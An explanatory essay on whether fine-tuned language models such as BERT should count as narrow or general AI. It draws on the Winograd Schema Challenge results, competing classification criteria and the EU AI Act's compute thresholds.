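# Classifying pretrained-then-fine-tuned models as narrow or general systems

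## What is at stake in calling a fine-tuned model narrow or general?

Most language systems now in use are trained in at least two rounds. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict missing or next words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, the same network trains further on a much smaller set of examples, often for a single job. Models made this way were the first to do well at several tasks that researchers had expected to need general, human-level intelligence. Roughly, a narrow system does one kind of job, and a general system can do many. A model with broad training and a single job fits neither category neatly, and how it is classified changes what its success is evidence for.

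A clear example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 to replace the Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Each item is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and a question about what the pronoun refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. People answer correctly without noticing the ambiguity, apparently by using what they know about objects and containers, and Levesque expected a machine to need similar knowledge.

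At a 2016 contest on pronoun puzzles, no program did much better than guessing. Three years later, systems that were pretrained and then tuned on similar puzzles passed 90%, as *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts. For one of these results, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (*WINOGRANDE*, 2019) took a pretrained model of the same type as BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018, and tuned it on about 41,000 pronoun puzzles written by crowd workers.

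The system that passed the test could be called narrow or general. After tuning, it only chose between two nouns, but it started out as a broad model of English, trained on text that nobody had picked with pronoun puzzles in mind.

### Tasks thought to need general intelligence

Researchers called problems of this supposed difficulty AI-complete, meaning that solving one would require general, human-level intelligence and so would also solve the rest of AI. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, credited the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, who modeled it on NP-completeness. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Erik Mueller's 1987 doctoral dissertation applies the same idea to AI, describing daydreaming as another AI-complete problem on the grounds that a solution to any one AI problem would solve the others.

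Language was described as AI-complete from early on. Mallery applied the label to computer understanding of text. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives vision and natural language as examples in its entry for *AI-complete*, and explains that all attempts so far had "foundered on the amount of context information" that the problems seemed to require. That sentence stayed in the entry from 1991 to 2003 with only the date changed. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* quotes a short version of the argument from Stuart Shapiro's 1992 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*: understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system.

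Machine translation joined the list for much the same reason. According to a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, handling arbitrary language seems to take broad general knowledge. The trophy sentence illustrates this well. In French, *trophée* is masculine and *valise* (suitcase) is feminine, so a translator has to write *il* for "it" if the object is too large and *elle* if it is too small. A human translator can only choose between them by first working out which object "it" refers to.

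People mostly used the label "AI-complete" loosely, to say that a problem was very hard. When Luis von Ahn and colleagues tried to define hard AI problems in 2003, they made hardness depend partly on whether the AI community agreed about it. Yampolskiy proposed a stricter definition. A problem is AI-complete if a "Human Oracle" (an imagined function with the combined abilities of all human minds) can solve it, and if every other problem that the Oracle can solve can be efficiently converted into it. The Turing test qualifies because an examiner can ask the machine any question, but chess does not because a board position can encode too little information.

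The old claim was also about complete solutions. Mallery wrote that a *full* solution to language processing required a full solution to AI, and expected increasingly sophisticated partial systems to come first. A high benchmark score is not a full solution, so a defender of AI-completeness can usually reply that the model solved a reduced version of the task originally listed, and sometimes that reply will be correct.

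### Two readings of the record

Machines now do very well on the tests researchers set for several tasks once called AI-complete. One interpretation is that narrow methods were enough, so the tasks never needed general intelligence and the people who called them AI-complete were wrong. Another is that machines succeeded only when models became general, so the old belief was at least partly right. Pretrained and fine-tuned models are awkward cases because supporters of either interpretation can cite them as evidence.

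In February 2011, before any system had solved the Winograd puzzles, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a prediction consistent with the narrow reading. He wrote to Ernest Davis, who constructed most of the original puzzles, that "very smart engineering types" would look for clever tricks to solve "this very narrow type of linguistic disambiguation problem" without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, now accept that he was correct and that success on the puzzles is not an adequate measure of common sense, let alone intelligence. In Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, the computational linguist Anna Rogers similarly says that after fine-tuning, BERT no longer models language in general, but only one task, or even one data set for that task.

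Hofstadter's forecast looks weaker on the question of method, though. He expected people to build tricks for this one kind of puzzle, but the recipe that worked was one other groups were using at the same time for very different problems. In April 2018 Sam Bowman, a linguist at New York University, and several collaborators released GLUE, a set of nine reading-comprehension tasks on which the best neural networks scored no higher than 69 out of 100. By October BERT had scored 80.5, and a year after that five systems on the leaderboard outranked the human baseline. Every task started from the same pretrained network, although each then got its own tuned copy. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that the field was somewhere in a gray area between solving language "in a very boring, narrow sense" and solving AI.

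It would be a stretch to put BERT at the far end of that range, since nobody thought it was as intelligent as a person. If its descendants' scores count as solving the Winograd task, the strong form of AI-completeness is already false for that task, whether we call the model narrow or general. The general reading can still support the weaker claim that the task required a model with broad knowledge of language and the world, and that work on pronoun puzzles alone would not have been enough.

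Some apparent successes support neither classification, because the model did not really solve the task. BERT scored 77 out of 100 when two researchers in Taiwan tested it on finding the unstated premise in an argument, close to the 80 that people score without practice. The researchers suspected that the phrasing gave answers away, and they found that just choosing a premise with the word "not" in it was right 61% of the time. After they removed such patterns from the data, Quanta Magazine reports, BERT's score dropped to 53, which is about what guessing would achieve.

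Whether a fine-tuned model counts as narrow or general matters beyond the history of the field because people disagree about whether society needs general systems to get the large benefits it hopes for from AI, such as new medicines or cheap expert advice. If these models are narrow, then many jobs that seemed to need general intelligence turned out not to, which is some reason to think specialized systems could deliver a lot of those benefits. If they are general, that argument loses many of its best examples. A specialized product might still do the work, but only after someone had trained a broad model to build it from, and anyone who wanted a world with only specialized AI would have to explain what to do about the broad model.

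### How the training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, the network produces an output for an example, a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the desired one, and an algorithm slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would reduce the loss. This repeats with more examples. All the kinds of training below use this loop, but they differ in their starting weights and data.

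**Training from scratch** starts from random weights and uses only data for the task. A translation network might train on several million English-French sentence pairs, and everything it can do with either language comes from those pairs. The method works when examples are plentiful, but few existed for pronoun puzzles, as Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues point out in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019). A network trained this way would have had to learn English vocabulary, grammar and facts such as the usual size of a trophy from about a thousand sentences.

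**Pretraining** also starts from random weights, but the data are broad, and nobody needs to label them because the text contains its own answers. For example, a training step might hide the word "born" in the sentence "George Bush was born in Connecticut in 1946". The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "born", so the loss is near zero when that probability is high and grows as it falls. BERT was trained to fill gaps like this using the words on both sides. OpenAI's first GPT model, also from 2018, was trained to predict the next word from the words before it, for a month, on nearly a billion words from 11,038 digital books. Large models today train on trillions of words. The model that comes out of this stage, before any tuning, is called a base model.

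Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and usually adjusts all of them in small steps, though some methods freeze the old weights and train a small number of new ones. In the 2019 experiment, Kocijan and colleagues hid the pronoun in each puzzle and had BERT assign probabilities to the two candidate nouns. The loss was low when the right noun had a high probability, with an added penalty if the wrong noun's probability came too close. Training on about 1,300 puzzles raised BERT's accuracy on the Winograd set from 61.9% to 71.4%. They also tuned the first GPT model on the same puzzles, which contain some tens of thousands of words, compared with nearly a billion in GPT's pretraining data.

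**Post-training** is the wider term for all training after pretraining. In a modern chat assistant, it usually spans many tasks at once. Given the question "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?", a base model may continue with three more household questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore tune it on tens of thousands to millions of instructions paired with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't give the model an answer to copy. For example, the model might write several versions of a computer program, an automatic test scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to make versions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers have devoted a growing share of their computing to post-training, so we can no longer assume that it only slightly adjusts the pretrained model.

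**Prompting** changes no weights. The user describes the task in the input, and the network continues the text. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples. BERT's score of 61.9% before tuning is a zero-shot result, since BERT could already fill in hidden words. A few-shot prompt includes a handful of examples, such as three English words with their French equivalents, followed by a fourth English word on its own. "Zero" refers only to the number of examples in the prompt. The pretraining text may well contain plenty of similar material, or even the test itself, a problem known as contamination. Davis put the original Winograd puzzles on the public web, where anyone collecting training text could pick them up.

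### Three kinds of system

Most systems that have done well at a supposedly AI-complete task were trained only on that task, pretrained and then fine-tuned for it, or pretrained and then only prompted. Models trained only on the task are the easiest to call narrow, because their data and use are both limited to it. Prompted models have the best claim to be general, because the same weights can resolve a pronoun and translate a letter. Fine-tuned models have learned from broad data, as general systems do, but are often used for a single task, as narrow systems are.

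The boundaries are not sharp. Before 2018, many networks that otherwise trained on a single task started with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that record associations between words and are learned in a small, separate pretraining step. Only the first layer of such a network had broad training, so the network sits close to the task-trained end. Kocijan and colleagues also tried adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which they trained BERT on 2.4 million automatically generated gap-filling sentences from Wikipedia that resembled Winograd puzzles, before tuning it on actual puzzles. A chat assistant is harder to place because its users only prompt it, but its developers have already tuned it on tasks they seldom list in full. It belongs with the prompted models if that tuning did not single out the task in question, which outsiders often cannot check.

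## Which properties could make a fine-tuned model narrow or general?

People use "narrow" and "general" for different properties, so a model's training history alone doesn't determine which word applies. Some writers classify a system by how it acquired its ability, and others by how many tasks the finished system can do, how many tasks developers could adapt the underlying model to, or how much human work each new task takes. Fine-tuned models are often narrow by one of these criteria and general by another.

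### How the system acquired its ability

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two approaches to building AI that does well at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimize a system specifically for each task. In the generalization-based approach, a system can take on new tasks with little or no training on them, because it generalizes from previous experience. Ngo compared task-based AI to electricity, which is powerful and general, but people still have to design a way to apply it to each job.

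Programs that play Go or StarCraft are task-based in this sense, since they do well only at games they have practiced a great deal. Ngo's example of generalization is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After pretraining, it set records on several other language tests without any tuning for them. Humans rely on generalization too. We got most of the skills we use at work from evolution and childhood, but hardly any of that learning involved the work itself.

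The best reason to classify systems this way is to help predict what the same method can do next. If a system learned an ability from a huge number of examples of one task, we should expect similar successes only where someone can collect a huge number of examples. Ngo thinks this would still include superhuman self-driving cars and perhaps most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. Running a company is harder to learn this way, because a chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the competitors, the company's culture and how all of these will change, and there are very few chief executives to learn from. A system that did this job well would probably have to learn most of its skill from other tasks.

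The classification depends on where we decide one task ends and another begins. Ngo describes the two approaches as parts of a spectrum, partly because the way we divide up tasks "can be quite arbitrary". For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero trained by playing against itself and then faced human opponents, who play differently. We could call that one task, or say that AlphaZero generalized from one task to a very similar one.

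The problem is worse for fine-tuned language models. In the 2019 experiment by Kocijan and colleagues, BERT received each pronoun puzzle as a gap to fill, the same format as its pretraining. The task can accurately be described as filling gaps in English sentences, which BERT had trained on from the start, so it did not need to generalize very far. It can also accurately be described as working out what a pronoun refers to, in which case most of BERT's training was on something else and some of its ability must have carried over.

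### How many tasks the finished system can do

A simpler approach is to ignore how a system was trained and count the tasks it can do now. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks, and narrow AI as systems for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", such as ranking search results or playing chess. Anna Rogers applies the same criterion when she remarks that a tuned BERT models only one task.

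The main advantage of counting the tasks a system can do is that anyone with access to the system can check the count. Testers can try different tasks and record the results, even if the developer has published nothing about the training data. The count also affects how easy a system is to evaluate. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that the obvious way to test a system with one defined task is to hold back some examples with known answers and measure how many it gets right. For a general-purpose system, evaluators have to choose questions that stand in for broad abilities such as reasoning, and scores on those questions are often a poor guide to performance in a real job. A BERT model tuned on pronoun puzzles is easy to evaluate with held-back examples, so for a tester it behaves like a narrow system.

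Counting tasks still requires a way to divide them up. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives two examples of general-purpose models. One is a biology model that solves chemical synthesis equations and writes treatment plans, and the other translates between languages and can also converse about other things. Two fairly different abilities within biology are apparently enough. A program that translates contracts, poems and recipes would presumably count as having only one ability, although a human translator might need to know something about law, poetry and cooking.

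It is also unclear whether to count only the tasks people use a system for or all the tasks it could do. Kocijan and colleagues used their tuned network only to compare the probabilities of two nouns, but it could still assign a probability to any word in its vocabulary. It could presumably still fill in a missing verb or a missing city. A researcher would have to test whether it did so as well as before the tuning, because a leaderboard score on one task doesn't measure that.

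### How many tasks developers could adapt the model to

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classifies a model as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so. The model keeps that status when someone adapts it "to primarily perform a narrower set of tasks". Adapting includes fine-tuning on a much smaller data set than the original, writing prompts, and building the model into a larger system. Any system built on a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose, so a spam filter made from a broad language model would qualify. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already extended the label to systems built on specialized models derived from general ones.

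The 2026 edition puts more weight on what a model can do, but adaptability still decides some cases. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 and other models that predict the structures of many kinds of molecules as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to other tasks, including predicting how proteins interact. They also define a foundation model as a general-purpose model designed to be adapted to a wide range of uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older wording, which includes systems that "can be adapted to perform" a wide range of tasks.

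Wang and colleagues argue for this rule. They describe a general-purpose model as one that developers train with self-supervision, where the correct answers come from the data itself, and don't train further for any specific task. A language model builds an internal representation of language as it learns to predict missing words, and it uses this representation for all later tasks. Fine-tuning may improve the model at one task, but the model still relies on the same representation. Fine-tuning also starts from a working model, and the people doing it don't need to know how the original was built. By contrast, developers usually have to rebuild a task-specific model from scratch to make it do something new. Wang and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose model tuned for a prediction task is still a general-purpose model, at least for the regulatory questions they discuss.

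BERT is a difficult case because it learned through self-supervision but doesn't write fluent new text. The argument about internal representations still seems to apply to it, since the versions of BERT fine-tuned for the GLUE tasks all relied on the same pretrained network. Classifying models by adaptability accounts for that shared dependence on a broad model.

Almost any neural network can be adapted to almost anything with enough new data. A developer could train a chess network on English text until it retained nothing it had learned about chess. The criterion therefore needs a limit on how much retraining counts as adaptation, and the 2025 edition says only that the new data set should be "significantly smaller" than the old one.

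A more serious problem is that a model's breadth may not have contributed to a particular success. Suppose a company tunes a broad language model on ten million labeled examples, and a network trained from scratch on the same examples does equally well. The tuned model would still be general-purpose under the 2025 rule, but its success would be poor evidence that the task needed a general model.

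### How much human work each new task takes

In the independently published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) defines a system as narrow in a given setting if a person has to change it from outside whenever the setting requires different behavior, regardless of how many tasks it can do. Kriuk concludes that foundation models are "(mostly) narrow" because people write their prompts, collect their tuning data and choose which documents to feed them.

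The monograph also proposes a way to measure the opposite of narrowness, which Kriuk calls adaptivity:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose to make the system work on a new task, h_max is the number for a hand-tuned specialist system, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. Suppose the specialist needs 50 settings. A fine-tuned model that needs 10 and performs as well as the specialist would have an adaptivity of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A prompted model that needs only 2 but reaches 75% of the specialist's performance would have an adaptivity of 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.72. The prompted model scores lower, even though it needs a fifth as many settings, because the formula also accounts for performance.

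Human work is worth examining because published results tend to leave it out. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty choices, from the learning rate to the rules for cleaning data, while papers usually report only the final version's performance. The Winograd results also depended on crowd workers, who wrote the roughly 41,000 puzzles that Sakaguchi and colleagues used for tuning. If every new task required that much work, it would be misleading to credit the model alone for the range of tasks it can do.

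Under the definition, a one-sentence request is an outside change, just like a new data set. An office worker asked to translate a letter also changes what they do because of someone else's instruction, and we wouldn't call that worker's intelligence narrow. The classification could also change without any change to the model, since the same weights would become part of a less narrow system if a second program wrote the prompts.

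Kriuk uses "narrow" and "general" inconsistently. The monograph's first chapter describes a large, fixed model that people can prompt into many roles as general but not adaptive, while the second chapter's definition makes the same model narrow. The first description seems better. Knowing how much human work a system needs is useful for judging how independently it operates, but a system that depends on instructions can still do a great many things.

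### Where EU law draws the line

Lawmakers have had to choose a definition because companies' obligations depend on it. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can do many different tasks well, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data as a typical case but does not require it. This approach is closest to classifying models by how many tasks they can do.

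The definition includes no test that a company can apply to its model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text description. The Commission uses computation because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each word or word fragment, so a model with one billion weights would reach 10²³ operations after training on about 17 trillion words or fragments.

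OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, with roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which is over the threshold. Google trained the larger version of BERT, which has about 340 million weights, with several hundred times less computation than the threshold. BERT would probably fall outside the legal category even before any tuning, although the rule of thumb allows exceptions for smaller models that are very general.

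There are also exceptions for large models with a single use. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained specifically to transcribe speech, using 10²⁴ operations. It generates text and its training compute is ten times the threshold, but if transcribing speech is all it can do competently, it is not a general-purpose model. The same applies to large models that only fill in damaged parts of images or only generate music. It would presumably also apply to a model trained only to translate, though the Commission doesn't list that example.

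All of these models were specialized from the beginning. If a model starts broad and is specialized later, its treatment under the guidelines depends on who did the tuning. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the same company does to it afterward counts as development of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks. The rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation.

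That threshold is very high. A third of GPT-3's training compute is about 10²³ operations. Tuning a model of that size on 41,000 short pronoun puzzles, with three passes through the data, would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁸, or about 25,000 times less. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not make the developer a provider. Even a company that exceeds the threshold only has to document its own changes and the new data it used.

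The European Commission has already raised the threshold once, from the 10²² operations in its preliminary proposal, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. It did so because universities and nonprofits had built several of its reference models only for research, and it did not think these represented the models the law should cover. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported on an internal note that listed a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July 30 update by the law firm Mayer Brown, still gives the threshold as 10²³ and lists no change to the definition of a general-purpose model among the amendments the EU adopted in 2026.

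A model trained with 5 × 10²² operations would therefore have met the computation test under the proposal but not under the final guidelines, even though its weights and abilities would be the same. This makes sense for a legal label, whose purpose is to assign duties. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model could pose risks to society as a whole, and its provider must also assess those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

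It is reasonable to leave most of these duties with the company that pretrained the model, since it has the relevant records. But we cannot tell from the legal label whether a tuned model's success at a task came from the pretraining or the tuning. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

### Applying the criteria to three systems

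The table below applies the four criteria to a BERT model fine-tuned on pronoun puzzles, a translator trained from scratch on English-French sentence pairs, and a large language model, such as GPT-3, that users prompt but don't fine-tune.

| Criterion | Tuned BERT | Task-trained translator | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquired the ability | Mixed | Narrow | Mostly general |
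| Tasks the finished system can do | Narrow | Narrow | General |
| Tasks developers could adapt the model to | General | Narrow | General |
| Human work for each new task | Narrow: new examples and more training | Narrow: new data and usually a new model | Narrow for Kriuk, but only a new prompt |

The translator is narrow on every criterion. Its developers optimized it for translation, it does nothing else, and they would usually have to start again for a very different task. This classification counts translation as one task. One could object that translating arbitrary text is already a broad ability, but the same objection applies to the other two systems.

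For the prompted model, the disagreement comes almost entirely from Kriuk counting a prompt as a human modification. Someone who regards a prompt as an ordinary instruction will call the model general on all four criteria. The entry for how the model acquired the ability includes "mostly" because a very large collection of web text may contain many examples of the task. A model whose training text included thousands of translated sentences has had some training in translation, even though nobody intended it.

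The criteria give the most varied results for fine-tuned BERT. It is narrow if we count what the finished system does and general if we count what developers could make from the underlying model. These answers don't contradict each other, because the first describes the tuned copy and the second describes the base model that Google released. Two people who argue about whether "BERT" was narrow may have different models in mind. Judged by the human work required, BERT falls somewhere in between, since each new task needs labeled examples and more training, but much less of both than a network with random weights would need.

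Both stages of training contributed to BERT's ability, but we need evidence to find out how much each contributed, and a clearer definition cannot settle that. How a model acquired its ability is also the most important criterion for assessing the old belief that certain tasks were AI-complete, because that belief was about what it takes to solve them. The small range of the finished system is weak evidence against the belief. A radiologist may spend all day reading X-rays, but that doesn't show that a broad medical education was unnecessary. The adaptability of the base model doesn't prove the belief right either, since a broad model may have been convenient without being necessary. Researchers can get closer to an answer by testing the same model before and after tuning, and by training a similar network on the same examples without pretraining.

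## What did pretraining and tuning each contribute to solving Winograd schemas?

Researchers have tested many pretrained models on the same 273 Winograd sentences, some straight after pretraining and others after tuning on similar puzzles. This makes the Winograd Schema Challenge one of the best-documented cases for separating the effects of the two stages. In 2019 systems, both stages raised scores substantially. A year later, a much larger model nearly matched the best tuned score without any tuning. These comparisons require caution, though, because the same model's score can change by 20 points depending on how researchers pose the question.

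### How a Winograd schema works

Each schema is a pair of almost identical sentences, like the "large" and "small" versions of the trophy sentence, in which one word decides which noun the pronoun refers to. Levesque, Davis and their colleague Leora Morgenstern planned to ask about one sentence from each pair, picked at random.

Guessing scores 50% because the sentences come in pairs. A program that always chooses the noun closest to the pronoun will get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it will average 50% on a random selection of sentences. The same is true of any other strategy that ignores the special word.

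Levesque's rules also excluded pairs in which the special word reveals the answer. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is not allowed, because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast is also not allowed, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. These rules made good pairs hard to write, and Davis could write only about three an hour. Other researchers later found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences.

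The test deliberately came with no training set. In their history of the challenge, Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, write that there is "no point in training an AI program to solve Winograd schemas specifically". They wanted to test programs that could supposedly work out pronouns in general. A good score was meant to indicate common sense that the program had acquired elsewhere, and training on schemas would weaken that inference. Most of the systems that later did well had been trained on puzzles of this kind.

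### The scores from 2016 to 2020

Six systems entered the 2016 contest. The qualifying round had 60 pronoun problems of a kind that Morgenstern and others collected mostly from books. Unlike true Winograd schemas, these problems had no twin sentences. The best entry, a neural network without a pretrained language model, scored 58%. Most of the others relied on hand-written facts that covered only the published examples, so they did no better than chance on new ones.

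The main difficulty for hand-built systems was getting the right information into them. One researcher's reasoning program solved 84% of the schemas when people translated each sentence into logic and supplied the background facts, but fewer than half when an automatic parser processed the sentences. This suggests that the final reasoning step was fairly easy, and that the hard parts were reading the sentence and finding the relevant fact. Pretraining on a lot of text could plausibly improve both.

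| Date | System | Tuning on pronoun puzzles | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry | No pretrained language model | 58%, on 60 other problems |
| 2018 | Several small language models combined | None | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | None | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | About 1,300 puzzles, plus Wikipedia sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | The same small puzzle collection | 83.1% |
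| November 2019 | RoBERTa | About 41,000 puzzles | 90.1% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | None | 88.3% |

People score between 92% and 97% in most studies. In the table, untuned GPT-2 is less than two points behind the tuned BERT system that beat it, so it is already difficult to give tuning all the credit.

### What 1,300 puzzles did for BERT

The May 2019 result is the most useful for comparing the two stages, because Kocijan and colleagues tested the same network before and after tuning. They tuned it on a collection of puzzles that 30 undergraduates had written for an earlier project. These puzzles were easier than the real test. One, for example, said that lions eat zebras because "they" are predators. The training portion of the collection had 1,322 examples, and the researchers removed six that closely resembled real schemas.

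The network was BERT-large, the bigger of two BERT models. If *s* is the sentence with a gap in place of the pronoun, c₁ the right noun and c₂ the wrong one, the loss was:

L = −log P(c₁|s) + α × max(0, log P(c₂|s) − log P(c₁|s) + β)

The first term is the ordinary gap-filling loss, and the second penalizes a wrong noun whose probability comes too close to the right noun's. The researchers set β to 0.2, so the penalty disappeared only when the right noun was at least 1.22 times as probable as the wrong one, and they set α to 20, which made the penalty steep. If a noun consisted of several word fragments, they averaged the fragments' log probabilities.

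The rise from 61.9% to 71.4% meant that BERT got 195 of 273 sentences right instead of 169. The tuning took 30 passes through the puzzles, and the researchers kept the version that did best on a separate set. A version also trained on the gap-filling sentences from Wikipedia got 198 right (72.5%), only three more. Training on the Wikipedia sentences alone did not change the score, so BERT apparently did not need more practice at filling gaps.

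Part of the improvement seems to have come from training on both twin sentences in a pair. In one comparison, a model trained on half the puzzle collection scored 70.3% when that half was made up of complete pairs, and 66.3% when it was made up of one sentence from each pair. Complete pairs reward a model for attending to the special word, because only that word distinguishes the two answers.

Tuning raised BERT's accuracy from 60.2% to 69.9% on the sentences that word associations cannot solve, about as much as on the whole set, so the improvement did not come only from learning more associations. But the tuned model was still unreliable. In about half of the sentences, the two nouns can be swapped and the sentence still makes sense, so the right answer should change. The tuned model changed its answer correctly in only 55% of these cases, up from 46%.

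It seems unlikely that 1,300 short sentences taught BERT the facts it needed about trophies, city councils and college fees. The closest thing to a test is an earlier network that trained on the same puzzle collection with ready-made sentence representations but no pretrained language model. It scored 56% on the Winograd set according to the 2022 history, or 63% according to the 2019 paper. The comparison is rough because its design differed from BERT's, but training on the puzzles clearly wasn't enough for every network to do well.

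### From 72% to 90%

Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted far more puzzles than experts could write. They paid crowd workers 40 cents per pair and varied the topics by having each worker take a word from a random how-to article. Other workers checked the puzzles and rejected about a third. The researchers then used an algorithm to find puzzles that simple classifiers could solve from statistical patterns, and kept those out of the test. The resulting collection, WinoGrande, has about 41,000 training puzzles, including the ones the algorithm filtered out, and a harder test set of 1,767.

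BERT scored about 72% on the original schemas after tuning on the old student-written collection. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, scored 83.1% after tuning on the same collection, and 90.1% when tuned on WinoGrande instead. Better pretraining therefore added about 11 points and the larger tuning set another 7, although the two models also received the puzzles in different formats, and making the changes in a different order might give a different split.

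The tuned network was not completely specialized either. Sakaguchi and colleagues also tested it on choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. It scored 84.4% without any tuning for that task, compared with 86.4% for a RoBERTa model tuned on the task directly. The tuned Winograd solver may have been less narrow than its use suggested, though this experiment doesn't show how well RoBERTa would have done before it was trained on any pronoun puzzles.

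On WinoGrande's own test, RoBERTa's score rose with more tuning, from 50.4% after 160 training puzzles to 67.6% after about 2,600 and 79.1% after all 41,000. People score 94%. When the researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on only the 9,248 puzzles that had passed the filter, both stayed at chance, even though training on about 10,000 unfiltered puzzles had produced a score of 74.7%. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) reports a suspicion that RoBERTa had learned to exploit a bias in the full collection. The filtered puzzles may also have been too hard to learn from.

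### The case for crediting tuning

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that most of the progress came from tuning and from flaws in the tests. They first changed the scoring so that a model got a point only if it answered both sentences in a pair correctly, which lowers the expected score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. They then retrained the RoBERTa system on WinoGrande and compared its scores under the two rules. The new rule lowered its score from 89.7% to 79.4% on the original schemas and from 71.5% to 58.5% on the WinoGrande sentences that have twins.

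The tuned model was also tested on incomplete sentences. One version removed both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Another kept only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". Neither version contains enough information to work out the answer, so getting both twins right more than 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, would mean that the model had found a shortcut. The model got both right 40% of the time without the nouns and 34% of the time with the partial sentence. On WinoGrande the figures were 31% and 22%, which suggests fewer shortcuts there.

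Elazar and colleagues needed a fair test of what the models had learned before tuning. Comparing the probabilities of "trophy" and "suitcase" can mislead, because a model may split one noun into more fragments than the other, and the number of blanks then hints at which noun fills them. So they replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the special word instead. The model had to choose between "large" and "small" to complete "the trophy doesn't fit because the trophy is too ___". When they tuned RoBERTa on both formats, it did better on this one, so the change probably didn't make the test harder.

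| Untuned model | Original schemas, single sentences | Original schemas, both twins right | WinoGrande, both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| BERT-large | 61.4% | 23.9% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.9% | 47.8% | 12.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 78.8% | 57.6% | 20.8% |

ALBERT is another relative of BERT. All three models scored below chance on WinoGrande. Even a model with no relevant knowledge can do this when twin sentences are scored as pairs. If it assigns a higher probability to "large" than to "small" whichever noun comes before, it will always get one twin right and the other wrong, so it will score 50% on single sentences and zero on pairs.

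Elazar and colleagues argue more broadly that no training set can teach all commonsense facts because there are too many. For example, one original schema depends on knowing that steel is strong, and a WinoGrande training puzzle includes the fact that a steel property is harder than a wooden one. A model could learn that fact from the puzzle and get the schema right, but it would learn nothing about styrofoam. They also measured performance as they added training puzzles, and found that it rose early and then nearly levelled off. On their account, a model with real common sense would need only enough tuning to learn the format of the question.

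### The case for crediting pretraining

The same experiments also contain some of the best evidence for the other side. Untuned ALBERT got both twins right for 57.6% of the original pairs, more than twice the rate for guessing. Elazar and colleagues set this result aside because the original schemas contain shortcuts. However, ALBERT still scored 54.8% after they removed the sentences that people had marked as solvable by association. On that subset, the tuned RoBERTa model scored 34% without the nouns and 25% with only part of the sentence. These controls used a different model and format, so we can't subtract their scores from ALBERT's, but they are far too low to explain its result.

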